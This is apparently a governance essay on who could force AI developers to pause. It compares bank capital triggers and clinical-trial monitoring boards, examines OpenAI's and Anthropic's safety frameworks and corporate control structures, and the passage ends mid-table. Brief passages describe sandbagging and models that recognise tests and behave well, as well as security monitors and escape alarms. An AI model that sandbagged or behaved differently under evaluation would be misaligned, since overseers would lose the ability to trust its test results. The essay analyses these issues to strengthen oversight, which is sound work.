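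The regulator then has 90 days to appoint a receiver to close the bank, or a conservator to take over its management. It may instead take another action if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still below the line on average in the calendar quarter that starts 270 days after it first fell below. The only exception is if the bank meets strict conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

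Congress passed these rules in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open through the 1980s, which increased the eventual losses. The rules were therefore aimed as much at hesitant regulators as at bad banks. Similar rules would suit a holder like the Council, which might hesitate to act if it came to like Tarn's managers. If the Council stayed silent for ten days after a certificate, Tarn's halt could begin automatically instead of waiting for the backup trust to act. A published refusal could lapse after 90 days.

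Less severe measures begin earlier. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and regulators restrict its growth. If it does not produce an acceptable plan, regulators treat it like a bank in the next category down, which means they can dismiss its executives or order it to end risky activities. A bank therefore gains nothing by withholding the plan. The same principle would counter the most common way of gaming a trigger at Tarn, which is to withhold the logs. If the company fails to hand them over on time, the Council may act as if they had shown an escape.

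### Why AI has no capital ratio

Capital works as a trigger because it measures the risk Congress was worried about, that losses would exhaust a bank's equity and leave the insurance fund to pay. The less equity a bank has, the smaller the loss that would do this. Every bank reports its equity in dollars, under common accounting rules, to examiners who can inspect its books. But the measure can fail. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised shortly before a run destroyed it in March 2023, partly because its accounts did not show the full fall in the value of its bonds.

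AI risk has no standard unit of measurement. The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to count, and several laws use it to decide which models they cover, but it doesn't measure safeguards. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but a powerful model under tight control may be safer than a weaker one that thousands of people can misuse. There is also no long record of AI catastrophes to show which scores are dangerous, whereas regulators have one for bank failures.

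Tests also become outdated. Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company suspected some of the test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A certificate of incorporation that named a score on the old test would have been out of date within months.

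A worse problem is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. Triggers based on a bank's equity avoid this problem, because the equity does not change when an examiner looks at it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposes either testing in a way that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper limit on what the model could do. Both are sensible, but the second relies on somebody's judgment instead of a measurement.

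Anthropic has tried to define a numerical threshold for AI that automates AI research. One part of it is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If a normal year of more computing and better algorithms is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing, a year at double the pace is equivalent to 81 times as much:

9 × 9 = 81

The arithmetic is exact, but Anthropic must first estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, then decide whether automation plausibly caused the increase. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps overall progress steady while other sources slow down. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a judge would find it even harder to apply.

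### Judgment under preset rules

Medicine has a better model for handling a danger that nobody can reduce to one number. Large clinical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent group of doctors and statisticians who examine the results during the trial. The board can see which patients received the drug and which a placebo, but the company paying for the trial usually cannot, so it cannot shape the results or react to a chance fluctuation.

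Before the trial starts, the board and the sponsor agree how often the board will review the data and what results would justify stopping. The rules have to allow for repeated reviews, because each extra test adds to the chance of a false result. If a drug does nothing, one statistical test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting an effect, but testing at five reviews raises the chance of at least one false result to about 14%. Many boards therefore require very strong evidence to stop a trial early on and somewhat less towards the end.

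These rules guide the board without replacing its judgment. The Women's Health Initiative gave more than 16,000 women either combined hormone therapy or a placebo. In 2000 and 2001 its board saw small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among the women on hormones. The evidence did not yet justify stopping, so the board let the trial continue but had participants told about the risks. In May 2002 the figures for breast cancer crossed the preset boundary, and a combined index suggested that the harms outweighed the benefits. The board recommended stopping, and the trial ended about three years early.

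The Council could work in much the same way. It would receive the raw evidence directly, meet on fixed dates, and write down in advance what would lead it to ask for more tests, restrict a model or halt it. If Tarn sued, the Council could show that it had followed rules it adopted before the dispute.

Unlike Tarn, a medical trial has a comparison group, so its monitoring board can count excess illnesses. Harm in a trial also accumulates one patient at a time, whereas the first clear sign of a dangerous AI model might be a disaster. The Council would have to act on weaker evidence than a medical board would accept, which is a reason to make its first response mild. It would also need more power than a monitoring board, which usually only advises the trial's sponsor.

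### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI's oldest trigger is the "stop-and-assist" pledge in its 2018 Charter. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition.

The pledge covers a whole company, not just one model, but it would be very hard to enforce because OpenAI decides which rivals share its values, which are careful enough and how close they are to building AGI. Its leaders could always conclude that OpenAI was ahead. Not For Private Gain reports that the Charter still contains the pledge and that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company to publish the Charter and adopt it as its principles. An attorney general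 could therefore ask what OpenAI has done to prepare, but would find it much harder to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to help Anthropic.

The Preparedness Framework is more precise. It sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

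Astra was the first model to test the rule on halting. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. This was a cautious approach, since OpenAI acted before it had proof. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August but left some smaller experiments paused. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards were good enough for release.

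Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had never updated the framework to specify the safeguards a Critical model required, so it was improvising them. The criticism is fair. The framework did lead OpenAI to slow down and tell the public, even though this set its research back considerably. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had met the condition, how much work to stop and when the new safeguards were adequate. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had identified the underlying weakness, which is that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

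OpenAI adopted a smaller, better-designed trigger that summer. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default when they are in doubt, whereas in June doubt had led OpenAI to carry on. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it watches, and the same employees still decide whether an alarm is false. Tarn could adopt the rule and send the alert to the Evaluator as well.

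In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers a wider range of harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the new framework's obligations are weaker. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and says that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. It bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not require development to stop at the Critical level.

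### Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained something closer to a fixed trigger, an undertaking not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call that month's rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

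The version in force from July 2026 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
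- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which one careless rival is only a few months behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all careful. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to Anthropic. This is a weaker trigger than the old policy's, though it may be a more honest account of what the company would do under pressure.

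Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop Anthropic from proceeding.

### Which of these can a state enforce?

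Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking a commitment only if the commitment is in the framework the developer publishes under that law. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, but its promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as going beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also says it addresses SB 53 in separate documents, so the state probably cannot fine it for breaking its commitments to delay unless those documents repeat them.

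| Commitment | Who decides that the condition is met? | Could a state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge | OpenAI | Perhaps, through its agreements with two attorneys general, but the terms are vague |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leaders, under the nonprofit committee's oversight | Probably not under SB 53, except where OpenAI misleads people about it |
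| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | Yes, by fines under SB 53 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Mainly its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably not directly under SB 53, except where Anthropic misleads people about it |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that publicly promised to halt at a certain level and secretly carried on could break this rule, even if the promise was voluntary. It would be much safer if it changed the promise first.

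The companies therefore have an incentive to put their clearest promises in the documents that the state is least able to enforce. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. A drafter can still start from the companies' thresholds, which reflect a good deal of expert work. But the certificate should copy the exact text it relies on, because if it refers to "the company's current safety policy", the company can change the trigger by revising that policy.

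### How often would the alarm be false?

Even an honest evaluator with full access will make mistakes, and because real emergencies are rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose the Evaluator carries out 20 reviews a year at Tarn, and one of them concerns a model that truly warrants a stop. Its test catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the pattern they produce is common. In an average year:

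true alarms = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

false alarms = 19 × 0.1 = 1.9

share of alarms that are right = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1.9) ≈ 30%

If every alarm led to a 180-day halt, false alarms would cause a total of 342 days of halted work a year across Tarn's models. The company's investors would soon demand, with some justification, an end to the arrangement.

The Evaluator could add a second test of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first test's. If it certifies an escape only when both tests raise an alarm, it catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of true cases, and false alarms fall to 19 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19 a year. It could instead certify an escape when either test raises an alarm.

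| Rule | True cases caught | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 1.9 | 30% |
| Both tests must agree | 64% | 0.19 | 77% |
| Either test is enough | 96% | 3.61 | 21% |

Requiring both tests makes an alarm much more believable, but misses more than a third of the dangerous models. No rule in the table is good enough to justify both a quick halt and a long one. A graduated remedy does not have to choose. Tarn could hold a model for 14 days after the first alarm while the Evaluator runs the second test, and extend the halt to 180 days only if that test agrees. Of the 1.9 false alarms, 1.71 would end after two weeks and 0.19 would lead to the full halt:

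(1.71 × 14) + (0.19 × 180) ≈ 58 days

Tarn would lose about 58 days a year to false alarms instead of 342, and 80% of dangerous models would still stop immediately. However, a fifth of those stopped models would resume after two weeks because the second test would wrongly clear them. The Evaluator should therefore keep a closer watch on any model it releases from a hold.

All of this depends on the two tests being independent. If both rely on the same incomplete logs, or a model can recognise both as tests and behave well, the second adds little. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, 30% of the alarms are still right. Different people should run the second test, using different methods and, where possible, evidence from outside Tarn, such as a cloud supplier's records.

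Testing models that are already under suspicion also helps. If 5 of the 20 reviews concerned dangerous models, one test would produce on average 4 true alarms and 1.5 false ones, so about 73% of the alarms would be right. A minor incident or a missed deadline is therefore a good reason to begin a review, even when it wouldn't justify a long halt.

Tarn's founders could add a short hold before the four stages already in their plan:

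1. The Council may hold a model for up to 14 days if one of the Evaluator's tests indicates unauthorised access, if Tarn misses a deadline for handing over records, or if two-thirds of the Council's directors give written reasons for believing that the model is dangerous.
2. The 180-day halt requires a certificate based on a second, independent test. If Tarn obstructs that test, the hold continues until it stops doing so.
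3. The Council may not order a second hold on the same evidence.

The directors' vote covers dangers that nobody thought to list, such as a model that helps to design a weapon without leaving its test environment. Tarn would lose two weeks to a mistaken vote, which its founders could reasonably accept. They would be much less likely to let the Council impose six months on its judgment alone.

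## Judging OpenAI's arrangement

Tarn's founders would let the Council hold one model for two weeks on its own judgment. OpenAI's nonprofit board had far broader power in November 2023. It controlled the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive without a trigger, a certificate or anyone else's consent. The board dismissed him that month, but he was reinstated four days later.

### November 2023

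The board had six members. On 17 November four of them (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner) dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. No court found the decision unlawful. Investors had bought interests in a subsidiary, which gave them no vote on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

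But investors and employees could put pressure on the board in other ways. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably not have gone ahead if the company collapsed. Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

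The directors could have refused, but they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the work would probably have continued there. The employees had no legal power over the board, but their freedom to leave was enough to defeat it.

Anyone who holds a right to stop a developer therefore needs practical support as well as a valid document. OpenAI's directors had not given the staff a reason they could assess, had no permanent successor ready, and had not agreed with Microsoft on what Microsoft would do. A certificate from an outside evaluator would at least have given the staff a reason. The episode is weaker evidence against a narrower power, such as a right to delay one release, because employees would keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive. A year-long halt to training, however, might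 well provoke the same revolt.

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent before OpenAI restructured, argues more harshly that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit controlling it only formally. This fairly describes that week in November. But a formal power can become effective again if officials insist on it, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did.

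### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The business would have run itself as a PBC, while the nonprofit paid for work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the attorneys general would then have lost nearly all their power to oversee the business.

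Under the arrangement that took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation then owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Most of the details are in a 27 October memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit. Its main clauses grant several kinds of rights.

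| Clause | Kind of right | Can the Foundation give it up? |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Appointment power | Yes, by giving up its Class N stock |
| The Foundation must approve six kinds of change | Veto | Yes, by giving up the stock or approving a change |
| The company's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Duty, with no holder of its own | Not without breaking the memorandum |
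| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) approves the company's safety and security actions | Veto | It can amend the contract with the company, but must send California any material amendment |
| The SSC can halt a release | Right to stop | It can change the committee's authority, after telling California |
| California gets 21 days' notice of major changes | Notice right | Only if the attorney general agrees |
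| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Notice right | Only if the attorney general agrees |

### Class N stock

Besides the sole power to appoint directors, the Class N stock gives the Foundation six vetoes. Its consent is necessary before the company can:

- amend its governance guidelines;
- change its public benefit;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
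- create other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions;
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The last veto applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", so it blocks one of the ways Tarn might escape its own clause. The veto over asset sales is less complete because it does not mention copies of the model weights.

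A larger weakness is that the Foundation may give up the stock, and with it the appointment power and the six vetoes. The memorandum leaves this decision to the Foundation's board. The directors would need to believe that giving up the stock served the charity's mission, and an attorney general could challenge them in court. The clause requiring 21 days' notice does not name a surrender of the stock, but it does list a change of control, and a surrender would probably count as one.

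Other stockholders have some power over the company's directors too. A two-thirds vote can remove a director, although Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate that the other stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's shares are not enough to block such a vote. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake fell to:

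26% × ($852 billion − $122 billion) ÷ $852 billion ≈ 22.3%

The other stockholders would then own 77.7%. If each share has one vote, about 86% of their shares would have to vote for removal:

66.7% ÷ 77.7% ≈ 86%

That would be hard to achieve. Stockholders could intimidate a director they thought cared too much about safety by threatening removal, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

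### The mission-only rule

OpenAI's certificate replaces the usual PBC balancing of interests with a stricter rule on safety and security matters. On those matters, directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule protects directors who delay a profitable model from claims that they neglected investors. It also prevents directors from citing revenue to defend a reckless release.

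How much this rule achieves depends on what "safety and security" means, which OpenAI has not publicly explained. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. A campaign against a law on dangerous models would greatly affect safety, but OpenAI could treat it as a public policy matter outside the rule.

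The mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity is also vague. Fortune (2026) quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, as saying that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when their mission does not explicitly refer to it. A state lawyer could answer that the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. The harder case is a director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits most from getting powerful AI quickly, and who could therefore approve a risky release while considering only the mission.

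### The Safety and Security Committee

When the board created the SSC in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the committee's four members (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board also passed a resolution that month setting out the committee's current authority, but OpenAI has not published the resolution.

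The 2025 agreements kept the committee within the nonprofit and required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so it does not have to show that any particular trigger has occurred. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

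Among arrangements with at least partly public terms, OpenAI's is the closest to a right to stop at a leading AI developer. But the express power to halt covers only releases, so it might not cover a model that escaped during testing. The committee also oversees the development of models, so its approval right may extend to a dangerous training run or to the use of a model inside the company. Only the contract could settle this, and OpenAI has not published it.

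Since the Foundation is a stockholder, Delaware's 2024 law on stockholder agreements probably makes the contract valid. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, which puts it in a strong position. But the Foundation and the company can also agree to weaken the contract. California must receive any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after it has taken effect. It must also receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how far in advance.

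### Notice, a court and a way out

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice must contain all the material facts, and the 21 days do not begin until it does. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

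None of this lets the attorney general forbid the change. The three weeks' notice gives time to negotiate, or to ask a judge for an order under charity law before the change takes effect. But notice of a corporate change gives no warning of a dangerous model. The attorney general is more likely to learn about models at the quarterly meetings that the company's senior staff must attend, if OpenAI raises the subject.

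Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, so if a judge intervened, they would probably order the Foundation to use its powers over the company. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. It is also not a court order, so the attorney general would have to sue and win before anyone risked punishment for contempt. Critics and members of the public are not parties and would struggle to enforce it.

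The memorandum has no end date, and the parties can terminate it only by written agreement. They don't need to ask a judge or tell the public. A later attorney general might have reasons to agree. Several of the opening paragraphs describe the jobs, offices and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and the company could offer more of these in return for ending the memorandum.

### Delaware's statement

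If California released OpenAI from the memorandum, Delaware's conditions would still stand. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a separate Statement of No Objection on nearly the same conditions, including the appointment power, the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt releases.

The two sets of terms differ in small ways. Only California gets notice if OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state. California's text also requires that, within a year, a "current" director of the nonprofit, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's announcement requires two directors who do not serve on the company's board.

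Delaware's legal position is stronger in one respect, because it chartered both the Foundation and the company. Jennings could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting its mission or, in an extreme case, try to revoke a charter. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### The first year

The best evidence that the arrangement works is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said that the SSC, a nonprofit committee, had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that the company had not pushed back. The staff did not revolt either. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and no one has seen what would happen if it refused a release that the company badly wanted.

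The July 2026 security incident was a harder test of the committee's oversight, and by September OpenAI had not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand or whether it had intervened.

For most of the year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men run companies that are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

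OpenAI met its deadline for a second Foundation-only director seven weeks early. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI from human feedback and is also a senior adviser at CAISI. He joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. A newcomer is probably more independent than an existing Foundation director who had just left the company's board, though California could have objected that he was a new director and not a "current" one.

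Christiano is also willing to criticise the company. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Dmytro Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian-language account of a TechCrunch report. The SSC had four members before he arrived. If all four have stayed, he and Kolter need one more vote for a majority, and that vote must come from someone who also sits on the company's board.

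The Foundation's record on staffing is poor. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors who must judge the work of thousands of employees. During the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

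The Foundation's directors already have the right to demand a full-time safety staff and apparently had not used it. They can't blame the company or a lack of money. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation's assets had reached $167 billion by December, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reproduces a New York Times report.

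It is less clear whether the company met its duty to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. It had published no report by early September, but it had almost two months left before the anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to describe when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and how it learned of safety incidents. Without those details, even a report published on time would not help an outsider judge the committee.

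### What going public would change

Altman said on the day of the restructuring that a stock-market listing was "the most likely path" for the company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing the following June, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its chief financial officer told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

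A listing would not by itself remove the Class N stock or the SSC's contract. But banks and new investors might ask OpenAI to weaken them, just as investors pressed it to restructure in 2025. Reducing the rights of Class N stock would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California. The SSC's contract has less protection, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive.

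Going public could also help outsiders. Listed companies must file their important contracts, so OpenAI might have to publish the one that defines the committee's powers. A listing would lower the threshold for a stockholder suit over the PBC balance to $2 million in shares, as it did at Anthropic.

### The critics and the replies

Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, though a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan. The nonprofit used to have management-level control of the whole business, the right to govern any artificial general intelligence that OpenAI built, and a claim on all profits above a cap. It now has ordinary shares, the power to choose directors, and a veto limited to safety and security.

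The group also worries about a warrant that will give the Foundation more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It could tempt the SSC to favour speed. The size of the temptation depends on how long a pause lasts. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires average growth of:

10^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 16.6% a year

If a six-month pause stopped all growth while it lasted, the price would have to rise by 17.2% a year over the remaining 14.5 years, only slightly faster than without the pause. The warrant therefore gives the Foundation little reason to oppose a short delay. It gives the Foundation a much stronger reason to oppose a wind-down, which would make the warrant worthless.

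*OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the agreements, is harsher about the shared directors. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes. Two of those three sit on the Foundation's board. The contract may not have been bad for OpenAI, but an independent parent would want to examine a decision like this closely.

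OpenAI defends the shared boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. It calls its structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The argument about fragmentation has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its models than outsiders would. But the chair of the SSC, who is an observer, gets the same information without having a vote or owing a director's duties to the company. More of the Foundation's directors could be observers too.

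The attorneys general also defend the outcome. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta said that the concessions he secured ensured that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and give priority to safety. Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". They obtained far more than OpenAI first offered, but their claim about priority is harder to accept. The agreements give safety special status in the company's documents but leave enforcement to directors who mostly serve on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

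### Who could force OpenAI to stop?

Applied to OpenAI's three main arrangements, the five questions have these answers:

| | Halt to a release | Replacement of the directors | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The SSC | The Foundation's board | The attorney general |
| What triggers it? | The committee's own judgment | The board's own judgment | A proposed change of control, mission, Class N rights or headquarters |
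| What does it order? | No release | New directors for the company | 21 days' warning |
| Who enforces it? | The Foundation, or an attorney general if it neglects its duty | The Foundation, or an attorney general if it neglects its duty | The attorney general, in San Francisco |
| Who can override or amend it? | The Foundation and the company, after telling California | The Foundation, by giving up its Class N stock | The attorney general and the Foundation together |

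The SSC can compel one kind of pause, a halt to a release. To stop a training run against the company's wishes, the Foundation might have to replace the company's directors with people who would vote for a halt. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors would have to agree, so Kolter and Christiano would need four colleagues willing to remove fellow members of the company's board, or themselves.

Nobody outside the Foundation can order a pause directly. An attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for failing to halt a dangerous model, but a judge would hesitate to overrule the committee on a technical question. The state would have a better case if the committee had never met, had not asked for the evidence or had let a funding round influence its decision. Bonta might also win an order in his pending suit against OpenAI without showing that the Foundation had failed.

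The Foundation can replace the company's directors within days. It can't on its own change the company's ownership or legal form, because amendments to the certificate of incorporation usually need a stockholder vote. The attorneys general had great influence over the 2025 restructuring because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. They would have less influence if OpenAI carried on without proposing a change.

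A wind-down would be harder still. The Foundation could appoint directors who favoured dissolution, but holders of a majority of the voting shares would also have to approve it. On the assumptions used earlier, and if Microsoft bought no shares in the March round either, Microsoft's stake fell to about 23.1%:

22.3% + 23.1% = 45.4%

Even with Microsoft's support, the Foundation would therefore probably need votes from employees or other investors, who would lose heavily if the company closed. If it got the votes, it could defend the closure better than Sweet Briar's directors, because OpenAI's Charter contains the stop-and-assist pledge. Delaware could seek dissolution without the stockholders' approval, but it would have to prove a serious abuse of the company's corporate charter.

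The Foundation could improve its position without a new law. It could hire engineers to work for the SSC, publish the committee's contract and appoint more directors who serve only the nonprofit. It could also ask the company to extend the power to halt releases so that it also covers training and internal use, and to write that power into the certificate. If the company refused, the Foundation could replace the directors responsible, provided its own board was willing to confront them.

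## Judging Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent like the OpenAI Foundation. Its nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees have no stake in the company and do not sit on its board, so they avoid the conflicts of interest that critics see at OpenAI. But they cannot order a halt. Since the company went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled most other votes.

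### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law whose trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

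The trust gets its power from a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions.

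Because the trust gained its seats in stages, Anthropic and its investors could see how it behaved before it controlled the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the trust gained seats. This was sensible for an untested body, but it meant that enough investors acting together could overrule the trustees.

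### What changed when Anthropic went public

Many published analyses of the trust describe documents that the public offering replaced. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes the position on 7 October, a few weeks before the offering. The board had seven seats. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and holders of preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats, one of which was vacant.

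The new structure appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that the company filed on 26 October. It has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it? | What can it vote on? | Does it carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
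| F | A company owned by the co-founders, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
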